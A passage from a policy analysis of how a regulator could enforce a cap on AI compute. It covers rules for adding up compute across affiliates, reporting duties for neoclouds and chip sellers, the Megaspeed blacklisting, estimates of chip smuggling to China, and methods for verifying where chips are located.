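FinCEN has also issued orders lowering the cash reporting threshold to $1,000, but only for check cashers, currency exchangers and similar businesses in certain border areas of Texas and New Mexico. Each order can last at most 180 days, and the current one runs until March 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). A compute regulator could use the same power to require reports of smaller rentals for a few months wherever it suspects splitting.

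### A model aggregation rule

The following draft requires the developer, which knows its affiliates, to add up compute, and has the regulator check the total against suppliers' records.

1. A developer's total is all the compute that it, and every company under the same control, can use at one time, from any supplier and under any kind of deal.
2. One company controls another if it owns at least half of it, directly or through a chain of companies. It also has control if it can in practice choose most of the directors or decide how the other company uses its compute.
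3. If a company owns at least 25% of another but less than half, the regulator presumes control until the developer proves otherwise.
4. Compute that any other company holds counts to the extent that it trains or runs models for the developer, or that the developer has a right to call on it.
5. If the developer controlled a company at any time in the past two years, all of that company's compute counts, except what the company shows that it uses for others.
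6. Compute that a company rents to unrelated customers counts toward those customers and not toward the company itself.
7. The regulator disregards any arrangement whose main purpose is to keep a total under the limit.
8. Using several suppliers or several companies is not an offense. Knowingly reporting a false total is.
9. A developer may ask in advance whether a company counts. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the developer may rely on its own reasonable reading until it does.

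The 25% presumption would cause some false alarms among well-known companies. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so the two companies' totals would be added together until one of them proved that Microsoft does not control OpenAI. A single ruling under the ninth clause could settle the question, and far fewer companies would need such rulings than have to explain themselves to banks.

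### Applying the tests to one group

Suppose the limit is 100,000 H100-equivalents and a fictional developer, Alder, has business with three other companies.

- **Alder** rents 60,000 in its own name and 20,000 through a wholly owned subsidiary.
- **Birch** is an affiliate. Alder owns 40% of its shares and chooses three of its five directors. Birch rents 40,000, of which 24,000 train a model for Alder and 16,000 serve Birch's own customers.
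- **Cedar** was an Alder subsidiary until its employees bought it six months ago. Alder kept no shares and no say in how Cedar is run. Cedar rents 30,000, of which 25,000 do contract work on Alder's models.
- **Dogwood** is an independent reseller. It rents 40,000 from major cloud providers and sublets 15,000 to Alder and the rest to unrelated companies.

| Test | Alder and subsidiary | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Total |
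|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Headquarters, traced to the ultimate parent | 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Ownership of at least 50% | 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Ownership, counting only the owner's share | 80,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 96,000 |
| Ownership of at least 25%, counted in full | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 120,000 |
| Actual control | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 120,000 |
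| Final benefit | 80,000 | 24,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 144,000 |
| Model rule | 80,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 160,000 |

Alder complies under the first four tests and exceeds the limit under the others, although the chips and their users are the same in every row. Counting only the owner's share seems fair to a passive investor, but Alder runs Birch, and this method would still leave 60% of Birch's compute out of Alder's total.

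The model rule gives a higher figure than the benefit test because it counts every chip that Birch rents. The 16,000 chips that serve Birch's customers do not currently benefit Alder, but Alder's directors could switch them to Alder's work at any time. If Alder proved that the other shareholders run Birch, only the 24,000 Birch chips that serve Alder would count, and the total would fall to 144,000.

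Adding up all the chips that the four companies rent would give Alder a total of 190,000. That would wrongly include 5,000 chips that Cedar uses for other clients and 25,000 that Dogwood sublets to unrelated parties. Cedar's 5,000 can be left out only if Cedar keeps records that separate its clients' work. Without those records, the model rule would put Alder's total at 165,000.

Dogwood's part is the hardest to verify. The cloud providers see one customer renting 40,000 chips, and only Dogwood and Alder know that 15,000 of them are Alder's. If Alder left them out of its report, the regulator would probably not notice unless Dogwood also had to name its customers.

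## Bringing smaller suppliers under the limit

Requiring neoclouds and resellers such as Dogwood to name their customers would mean regulating a couple of hundred companies, many of them young, short of cash or based abroad. Leaving them out would make the law simpler, but buyers would then acquire a very large amount of compute outside the limit.

### How much compute the smaller suppliers sell

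Neoclouds had more than $25 billion in revenue in 2025, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group, cited in @IT's *ネオクラウドはなぜ「AWS、Azureとは別物」なのか？* (2026). Fourth-quarter revenue was $9 billion, 223% more than a year earlier. Synergy expects nearly $400 billion in 2031, but that forecast assumes 58% growth every year and deserves some skepticism.

A law that limited only what a developer could get from major cloud providers would not cover contracts that developers have already signed with smaller suppliers. Gibson (2026) reports in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, both neoclouds, in 2026. At $2.35 an hour, the August 2026 price of an H100 on a one-year contract, $80 billion would pay for about 3.9 million H100-years, or 780,000 H100s for five years. Newer chips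 usually cost less for the same computing power, so the real quantity may be higher.

The major providers could still earn revenue from a developer that had reached its limit with them. Amazon, for example, could rent 50,000 chips to a neocloud, which could sublet them to the developer.

Naming neoclouds in the law may not close the gap, because the category has no settled boundary. In the first quarter of 2026, neoclouds had 5% of a cloud market worth $129 billion, according to Synergy figures in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Річний обсяг продажу світового хмарного ринку перевищив пів трильйона доларів*. That is about $6.5 billion, well below the $9 billion of the previous quarter. Synergy describes neoclouds as growing quickly, so the two counts probably use different definitions. The article's list of neoclouds also includes Oracle, one of the five largest owners of AI compute, and OpenAI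 and Anthropic, which are mainly customers.

When Microsoft serves OpenAI with chips it leases from Nebius, a law that distinguishes major from minor suppliers would have to specify which company is the supplier. If both companies reported the chips, the regulator might count them twice. A simpler rule would drop the distinction and require every company in the chain to report what it rents out and to whom. The chips would count once, toward the limit for the company that trains or runs models on them.

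### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company now on the Entity List, began in 2023 as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business and became a very large supplier in about two years. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. At $50,000 per H100 in a new server, that would be about 92,000 chips. Bloomberg later called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

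Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. That total is a poor measure of Megaspeed's purchases. It combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, and includes about $300 million of cloud service agreements between Megaspeed's own companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

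Individual entries are more useful. Two of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* describes a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system. Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each 72-chip Blackwell rack, so these systems are probably the same kind of rack. If so, the 1,055 systems would hold about 76,000 chips.

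The deposit per system was as large as the order value per system, which suggests that Alibaba's subsidiary put up roughly the full price of hardware it would only rent. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, also pledged its equipment to Apex as collateral, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. If these reports are accurate, Apex was close to being the buyer in economic terms.

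None of this establishes smuggling. Reuters could not tell from the records who ultimately used the capacity, whether Chinese companies used it remotely, or whether any hardware went to China, Mint notes. On most lawyers' reading of the rules at the time, renting chips in Malaysia to Alibaba would have been lawful, but shipping them to China without a license would have been a violation. US investigators have been looking into possible shipments. Tom's Hardware reported that officials had noticed that Megaspeed's chip imports did not match the capacity of the data centers it disclosed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a US law firm to review its compliance and inventory its chips. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips.

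The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring pointed to possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed an executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges when they described the investigation in November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

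Other governments have not reached a finding either. Singapore's authorities investigated in 2025 but complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 and reportedly found unused racks and no Nvidia chips, which could mean that the chips were diverted or that the site never opened.

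On November 23, 2026, BIS put seven companies on the Entity List: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, Apex, Speedmatrix and three others with ties to Megaspeed. The notice, quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing products, but does not specify the products or the intended recipients. BIS will generally refuse licenses to ship US-controlled goods to these companies.

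BIS had trouble with basic facts about the Megaspeed group. It listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but the Malaysian government replied that the company is Indonesian and does not operate in Malaysia. Another listed company, MSFusion, appeared in 2024 as a wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, but by 2026 its sole shareholder was a Cayman Islands company. A regulator that relied only on an ownership test might have lost track of it.

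Former US official Chris McGuire argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed. The listing lacks the footnote that extends some listings to foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. BIS disagrees and appears to be right about the most advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips made anywhere in the world.

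### How the landlords responded

Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026, after the US investigation began. US banks that had lent money for Bridge's Malaysian site then tightened the wording of their loan documents. DayOne, the other large Johor landlord, was still renting 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix in November. That could power roughly 16,000 H100-equivalents at the average power use of OpenAI's fleet, about 1.1 kilowatts each.

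DayOne began contacting its lenders the day after the listing. It told them it would end the Speedmatrix contracts within 90 days, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. It had strong financial reasons to do so, because its planned US share offering was on hold and it would have to cut all links to Megaspeed to win investors back. The Malaysian government also said it would advise all the country's data center operators not to host or serve the seven companies.

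The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a site in Johor run by YTL Power, a Malaysian company. YTL called reports that its data centers had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", and said it provided space, power, cooling and connectivity.

DayOne stopped renting to Megaspeed's subsidiary seventeen months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia's internal list did not bind landlords such as DayOne, and BIS took more than a year after its site visit to publish a list that did affect them. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

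The listing may have been slow for reasons unrelated to Megaspeed. BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters reported that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid tension with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. A list of suspect companies requires a separate decision for each company, and politics can delay any of those decisions. Duties that apply to all suppliers do not have this weakness, although someone still has to enforce them.

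### Earlier plans to identify cloud customers

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would have required compute providers to carry out know-your-customer checks like those at banks, keep records, and report high-risk customers. These duties would have applied only above a threshold of compute high enough to indicate frontier AI development, to spare ordinary customers, and the government would have changed the threshold as technology advanced. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to build the staff and expertise to run the scheme, and to persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

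BIS proposed a broader rule on January 29, 2024. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces it to two presidential orders, one from 2021 on malicious cyber activity and one from 2023 on AI. The rule covered infrastructure as a service, the rental of basic computing resources such as servers and storage. According to the law firm Blank Rome, all US providers and their foreign resellers would have needed written programs for identifying their customers. The rule would also have let Commerce restrict service to particular foreign customers or countries.

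Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when they knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*).

The proposal would have been a poor template for a domestic cap. It covered foreign customers, so a regulator would not have learned from it how much compute OpenAI or Anthropic rented. The duty to report also depended partly on what a model might be able to do, which is hard for a cloud company to judge, and BIS left the Secretary of Commerce to set the test.

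The definition of the service was also too wide. It would have included content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name lookup, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. These services help move web traffic, and few of the companies that run them have anything to do with training AI.

Commerce appears never to have made the rule final, and Lu was still describing it as a draft in autumn 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The customer identification program rested on the 2021 order, from Trump's first administration, so it could in principle have gone ahead without the reports. Egan and Heim's scheme did not become law either. The customer checks in the remote access rule concern only data centers abroad.

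### Duties for every supplier, or only for large ones

A drafter can reach the smaller suppliers from below, by giving them duties, or from above, by counting the chips they buy.

| Approach | What the regulator learns | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every supplier identifies every customer | Who rents from whom, at any size | Users behind an intermediary, unless the supplier asks further | High for suppliers with many small customers |
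| Only suppliers above a certain size have duties | Who rents from the large suppliers | All compute from exempt suppliers | Low |
| Every supplier reports its large customers | Every large rental | One developer's many small rentals | Low for most small suppliers |
| Chip sellers report their deliveries | Who bought chips, and how many | Who uses them | Low, because few companies sell AI chips |

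Exempting small suppliers recreates the gap the law is meant to close. Suppose the exemption covers any supplier with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents. If all 190 neoclouds that Uptime Institute counted were just below that size, they could rent out almost 1.9 million H100-equivalents without reporting it, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Many neoclouds are smaller than that and some are much larger, so the real exempt capacity would be lower. But the exemption would also give a large supplier a reason to split into several small ones.

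A threshold based on the customer's size avoids this. A rule could require every supplier, however small, to report any customer that uses more than 1,000 H100-equivalents at once. A customer of that size spends about $20 million a year, so a small neocloud would have few such customers and would already know them well. Datasection, for example, would have had to file one report for each of its big contracts in Osaka and Sydney. The report would have to name the company that uses the chips as well as the one that signed the contract. Otherwise, Datasection could have named only NowNaw, the signer.

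This approach still misses a developer that rents 900 chips from each of many suppliers. The developer's duty to report its total would cover those rentals. Suppliers could also keep records of smaller customers, which the regulator could check if it doubted the reported total.

### Counting at the chip seller

Counting upstream is attractive because it involves so few companies. Nvidia dominates sales of AI chips to neoclouds, and Commerce could get Megaspeed's purchase history by asking Nvidia alone. Nvidia also reportedly limits its cloud partners' Chinese business and, according to The Straits Times, already requires them to provide some of the know-your-customer information a regulator would want.

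Nvidia's records are less useful for identifying who uses the chips. A delivery record could show how many Blackwells Megaspeed received, but not that Apex had paid a deposit for them. Many chips also reach their owner through server makers such as Aivres, so the reporting duty would have to cover each chip until someone installs it in a data center.

A count of sales would also miss chips that companies install in their own data centers instead of selling. Google and Amazon do this with large numbers of the AI chips they design, which they rent to developers. To count these chips, including Amazon's 700,000 Trainium2s in Indiana, the law would have to treat installing a chip in its designer's own data center as a delivery.

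New chip designers may appear too. The remote access rule also controls the factories that make and package chips, which need a license to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized", according to Holland & Knight. A domestic regulator could find new designers by asking the same factories which companies they make AI chips for and checking the answers against its list of chip sellers.

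Delivery reports are most useful when the regulator compares them with suppliers' reports. Suppose chip sellers report that a neocloud received 30,000 H100s, and the neocloud reports that three large customers use 22,000 and small customers use 3,000. The regulator can then ask about the remaining 5,000, which may be idle, resold or used by a customer the neocloud left out. US officials made a similar comparison for Megaspeed, but they could check its imports only against the data centers it chose to disclose.

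A cap should require both delivery reports from chip sellers and reports on large customers from every compute supplier. Neither is enough alone, and together they require little from a neocloud whose customers are all small. Delivery records become outdated as chips change hands, so the regulator would also need to know about resales.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure duties

Malaysia is trying to collect this kind of information after most of the chips have arrived. It did not require a license to import AI chips or make data centers name their end users. Industry sources estimated that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity served the Chinese market. Since July 2025, it has required a permit to move advanced US AI chips out of the country, but that rule does not cover who uses the chips that stay.

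On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a planned law would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and how many GPUs they import. The government also wants to know who operates each center and where it is. The minister said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

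The duties in Malaysia's planned bill will cover only GPUs that are subject to US export controls. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the bill will probably not reach Parliament until 2027 and that the ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Some Malaysian operators have until mid-February to obtain licenses under the US rule, so they will have to identify their customers long before Malaysian law requires it.

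The minister's description leaves gaps that a drafter could avoid. A literal duty to count GPUs would leave out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which do the same work. Counting chips would also treat a B300 and an H100 as equal. And if the duty covers only imports, an operator that buys chips from another company inside Malaysia may have nothing to report.

Electricity use provides a rough check on reported chip counts. A center that reports 20,000 H100s but draws only two megawatts would need to explain the mismatch. But power use alone is a poor basis for estimating the number of chips, because it also depends on the type of chip, the cooling and how busy the machines are. The Vanguard USA reports that Tom's Hardware called such an estimate "virtually impossible".

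The hardest part is getting information that operators do not have. Many offer colocation, in which the tenant brings its own machines. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, pointed out that these operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips, and that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. A law should therefore require the operator to report the tenant's name and power use, and the tenant, which runs the chips, to report its customers.

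### Objections

Smaller suppliers could argue that compliance costs would hurt them much more than they would hurt Amazon or Microsoft. Slack and colleagues called the 2024 proposal's requirements "potentially burdensome", and many neoclouds have little cash to spare. This objection is strong if every supplier must verify every customer, but much weaker if suppliers report only large customers, because a neocloud that has borrowed against a customer's contract has already had to satisfy its lenders about that customer. In American banking, much of the compliance cost came from adding up many small transactions, work that a compute cap can leave to the developer.

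Companies also have good reason to keep their computing contracts private. A rival could learn a lot about Anthropic's plans from a list of its suppliers and how many chips it had reserved with each. Tan suggested that Malaysia set up a secure, confidential channel for reports, and a domestic regulator would need one too. The law would also have to say that the reporting duty overrides confidentiality clauses in existing contracts.

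Lu argues that a US regulator that forced cloud companies to hand over customers' data could violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, especially if customers have encrypted the data. Microsoft, Amazon and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, which hides data from the cloud company even while the chips are processing it. Lu argues that ordering a company to build a way around these protections would also be compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

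Lu's argument leaves room for a compute cap, because it separates customers' data from measurements such as the processing power used or the length of a training run. Lu thinks suppliers may report these measurements. No court has ruled on a compute reporting law, so this is only a legal scholar's opinion, but a drafter can reduce the risk by limiting suppliers' reports to who the customer is and how much compute it uses. If the cap has exceptions for particular uses, the law could require developers seeking one to provide the evidence themselves, so that the cloud company doesn't have to look for it.

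Strict duties might push business to other countries. Malaysia provides some early evidence, although its losses would come from the US controls, not its own disclosure plans. The bank CIMB estimated that the controls could lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, with data center operations disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction postponed, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. In The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, a Johor property consultant said capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". Both judgments came within weeks of the rule, too early to show where investors will go.

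A domestic cap is harder to avoid by renting abroad if it counts a developer's compute worldwide. OpenAI, for example, would gain nothing under the cap by renting in Johor instead of Virginia. A foreign neocloud might refuse to report to an American regulator. But if the regulator presumed that a developer used all the capacity of any non-reporting supplier it rented from, the developer would have a strong reason to choose suppliers that report.

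A developer could still move its headquarters abroad. Under current export rules, a developer that moved to Singapore would lose American companies' exemption from the license requirement for chips going there. But it could still rent compute from American cloud companies, so the cap would also have to cover those companies' sales to foreign developers.

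## Following chips through resale and private sales

Delivery reports show who received a chip when it was new. Suppose a neocloud buys 30,000 H100s to serve hospitals and banks, and two years later sells them to a developer that has already reached a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia reported the original delivery correctly, and the resale involved no order from a chipmaker. A regulator that checks only first sales would still count 100,000 H100-equivalents for the developer instead of 130,000.

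The gap widens as chips accumulate. Buyers worldwide acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. If owners resold 1% of that stock in a year, that would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the limit in the example.

Chips can also pass through several companies before anyone installs them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some buyers purchase directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server makers or a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. They conclude that a regulator could not feasibly trace every chip through that network.

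### Four ways a chip can reach a new user

| Event | Owner | Location | User | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One US company sells used chips to another | Changes | Usually changes | Changes | Generally lawful, with no duty to report |
| A Malaysian company sells controlled chips to another company in Malaysia | Changes | Same country | Changes | A transfer under US export rules, which may need a license |
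| A company sublets capacity it has rented | Same | Same | Changes | Lawful, unless the new user's access needs a license |
| A buyer ships chips to a country its license does not cover | May change | Changes | Usually changes | Diversion, which is illegal |

Only the last of these is smuggling. The others are ordinary business transactions, and they matter more for a domestic cap because a developer could use them openly. A sublet is the hardest to detect, since the chip stays in the same rack under the same owner. Location tracking would miss it, and only suppliers' reports on their customers would reveal it.

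Most of the public evidence, however, is about diversion to China.

### Estimates of smuggling to China

Reselling restricted chips is not a crime in China, so some sellers have talked to reporters. In the August 2024 New York Times article *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, a Shenzhen vendor described companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another showed evidence of a $103 million delivery. Researchers have used such accounts to estimate the total trade.

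*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Its model covered small orders through shell companies and larger ones through cloud companies that acted as fronts. The researchers gave each uncertain quantity, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, a range based on press reports, then simulated many combinations of values. As a rough check, they found 132 online listings in China that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

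Epoch AI made two estimates of the total through 2025. The first, based on diversion, added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled the result up for undetected cases. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second, based on resale, multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. Epoch blended the two into a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute at the time.

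| Estimate | Period | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree partly because they share material. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale estimate used CNAS's assumptions about sellers. All three also depend on many of the same news stories.

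Epoch AI's diversion figure relies heavily on two cases. Its list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which a case involving the server maker Supermicro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. No court has ruled on either allegation, and the model allows for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips reached China. The share of smuggling that is detected is even less certain. Epoch AI puts it between 10% and 80%, so the same detected cases could imply totals that differ by a factor of eight.

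Trade records provide newer evidence that doesn't depend on these models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $50,000 per chip in a new server, the $3.2 billion gap would equal 64,000 chips, about a tenth of the 660,000 estimate. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips. Still, a gap this large supports the view that Malaysia is an important route.

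C4ADS (2026), a Washington research nonprofit, counted only chips that official and commercial records named. It found 50 diverted shipments worth a total of $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought in about six months. These counts are far below the modeled estimates, but most smuggled chips would not appear in records under their real names. The combined evidence makes it hard to doubt that tens of thousands of chips reached China. Epoch AI's median is a reasonable central guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

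### Aivres and Inspur

The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* shows how hard it can be to tell a lawful sale from an unlawful one. Reporters examined thousands of shipment records and corporate documents about Aivres, the California server maker that supplied Indosat. The United States put Aivres's Chinese parent, Inspur Group, on the Entity List in March 2023 and added some Inspur subsidiaries two years later, but not Aivres.

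From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers and equipment with Blackwell chips. The buyers included data centers that serve Alibaba and ByteDance. Most lawyers thought it was lawful at the time for Chinese companies to use chips remotely in this way. But US law forbids companies from buying restricted goods on behalf of a listed company. One analyst told the Times that Aivres worked with the same servers, employees and offices as Inspur, which raises the question of whether it was buying for Inspur. BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres, because it excludes US companies.

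A separate trade looks more like diversion. Maginfra, a Chinese company founded in 2025, imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. Over 1,500 of them had prices typical of high-end AI servers, though the customs records do not describe the chips. The supplier was a Malaysian electronics company that also does business with Inspur's subsidiaries. Maginfra has no direct formal link to Inspur, but it has an office down the street from Inspur's headquarters and shares some of Inspur's former inventors.

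Inspur, Aivres and Maginfra did not respond to the Times. Officials said that a federal inquiry into Aivres had begun, but the newspaper could not establish its status. Earlier in 2026, one part of the US administration had approved Maginfra for a license to buy H200s, even though the company's purchases deserved a closer look.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

| Case | Quantity alleged | Outcome |
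|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported from October 2024 to May 2025 | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors charged two other businessmen. |
| Florida | 400 A100s (the generation before the H100) shipped to China, plus 10 supercomputers with H100s and 50 H200s that agents intercepted | Prosecutors announced charges in November 2025 |
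| English, Kelly and Zheng | 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, then 500 more servers | Both orders failed. Zheng's arrest and the other two men's surrender followed in March 2026. |
| Supermicro co-founder and two others | $2.5 billion of servers | The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty |

The $160 million figure in the Gatekeeper case comes from the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. The other two men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, faced charges of conspiring to violate export law and to smuggle goods (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Hsu faced up to ten years in prison (The Washington Times, 2025).

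The value alleged in a case is a poor guide to how many chips arrived. The Wire China describes court papers about one Hao Global order of 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s for $55.6 million, or about $23,000 per chip. At that price, the $160 million alleged in the case would buy about 6,900 chips, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. Those 1,776 are about 1% of all the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

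The Supermicro case has the same problem on a larger scale. Prosecutors specifically place $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers in China, about a fifth, although they allege that most of the rest also went there. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the case does not name Supermicro itself. Fortune (2025) reported that law enforcement stopped two of the four alleged shipments in the Florida case.

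Checks before a sale sometimes work. Gerut reports that a supplier's compliance staff blocked the first order in the case against English, Kelly and Zheng. Fines alone probably do not deter smugglers, though. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million, twice the value of the chipmaking equipment it had illegally shipped. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of diversion comes to light. If smugglers paid twice the chips' value in each of those cases, their fines would average half the value of all the chips they smuggled. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a markup at least as large as the average fine. Prison and seizure are further deterrents, but on these figures better detection seems likely to do more than bigger fines.

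### Checking where chips are

Avellar and Grunewald reviewed checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rated how hard each would be to evade, based on their own judgment rather than tests.

| Check | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | Readiness and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through sales and shipping papers | That the papers agree with one another | That the papers are genuine | Mostly in use; low |
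| Visiting the data center | That particular chips are there that day | Who uses them, or where they go afterward | In use; high |
| Live video of the data center | Much the same, at lower cost | That nobody has faked the scene or the video | Close to existing practice; medium |
| Asking for randomly chosen chips back within a day or two | That those chips were nearby | Who had been using them | New; high |
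| Timing a signal to the chip | That a working chip is within a certain distance | Anything about chips in transit or switched off | New, with a working prototype; high |
| Auditing what a cloud provider supplied to each customer | How much each account received | Who stands behind an account | New; medium |

All of these checks need an accurate list of where each chip should be. Export filings record shipments but not current inventories, and ordinary US recordkeeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs. Without an accurate list, an inspector can notice only gross mismatches, such as a building too small for the chips its owner bought.

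An inspector with a list of a company's chips by serial number can usually tell whether many are missing by checking a small random sample. If 5% of the chips are missing, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.95). If 1% are missing, the inspector needs a sample of 299 for the same chance. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia could account for only 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. If the other 37% really are missing, a sample of ten has a 99% chance of including at least one.

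That arithmetic holds only if the inspector can recognize the right chip. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers they had already sent to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend confirming that equipment works and checking the identity of the staff who present it. A stronger test is to switch on the chip and have it prove its identity with the secret cryptographic key built into each advanced chip.

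Asking owners to return chips shifts work from inspectors to the owners. Avellar and Grunewald consider the burden small because data centers already replace failed chips, at about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056. That holds for very large operators, but a neocloud with 10,000 chips would expect to replace about 45 a year, and returning another 59 would more than double that number. The regulator would also need trained staff and secure storage near the chips. It could request fewer chips from small companies and accept a lower chance of detection.

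A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with its own key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of round-trip time. A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 500 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fiber.

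A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delays. Operators can manipulate the timing, and the method fails if an adversary takes over the servers that send the messages. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many servers near high-risk borders. They estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which are small sums for Nvidia.

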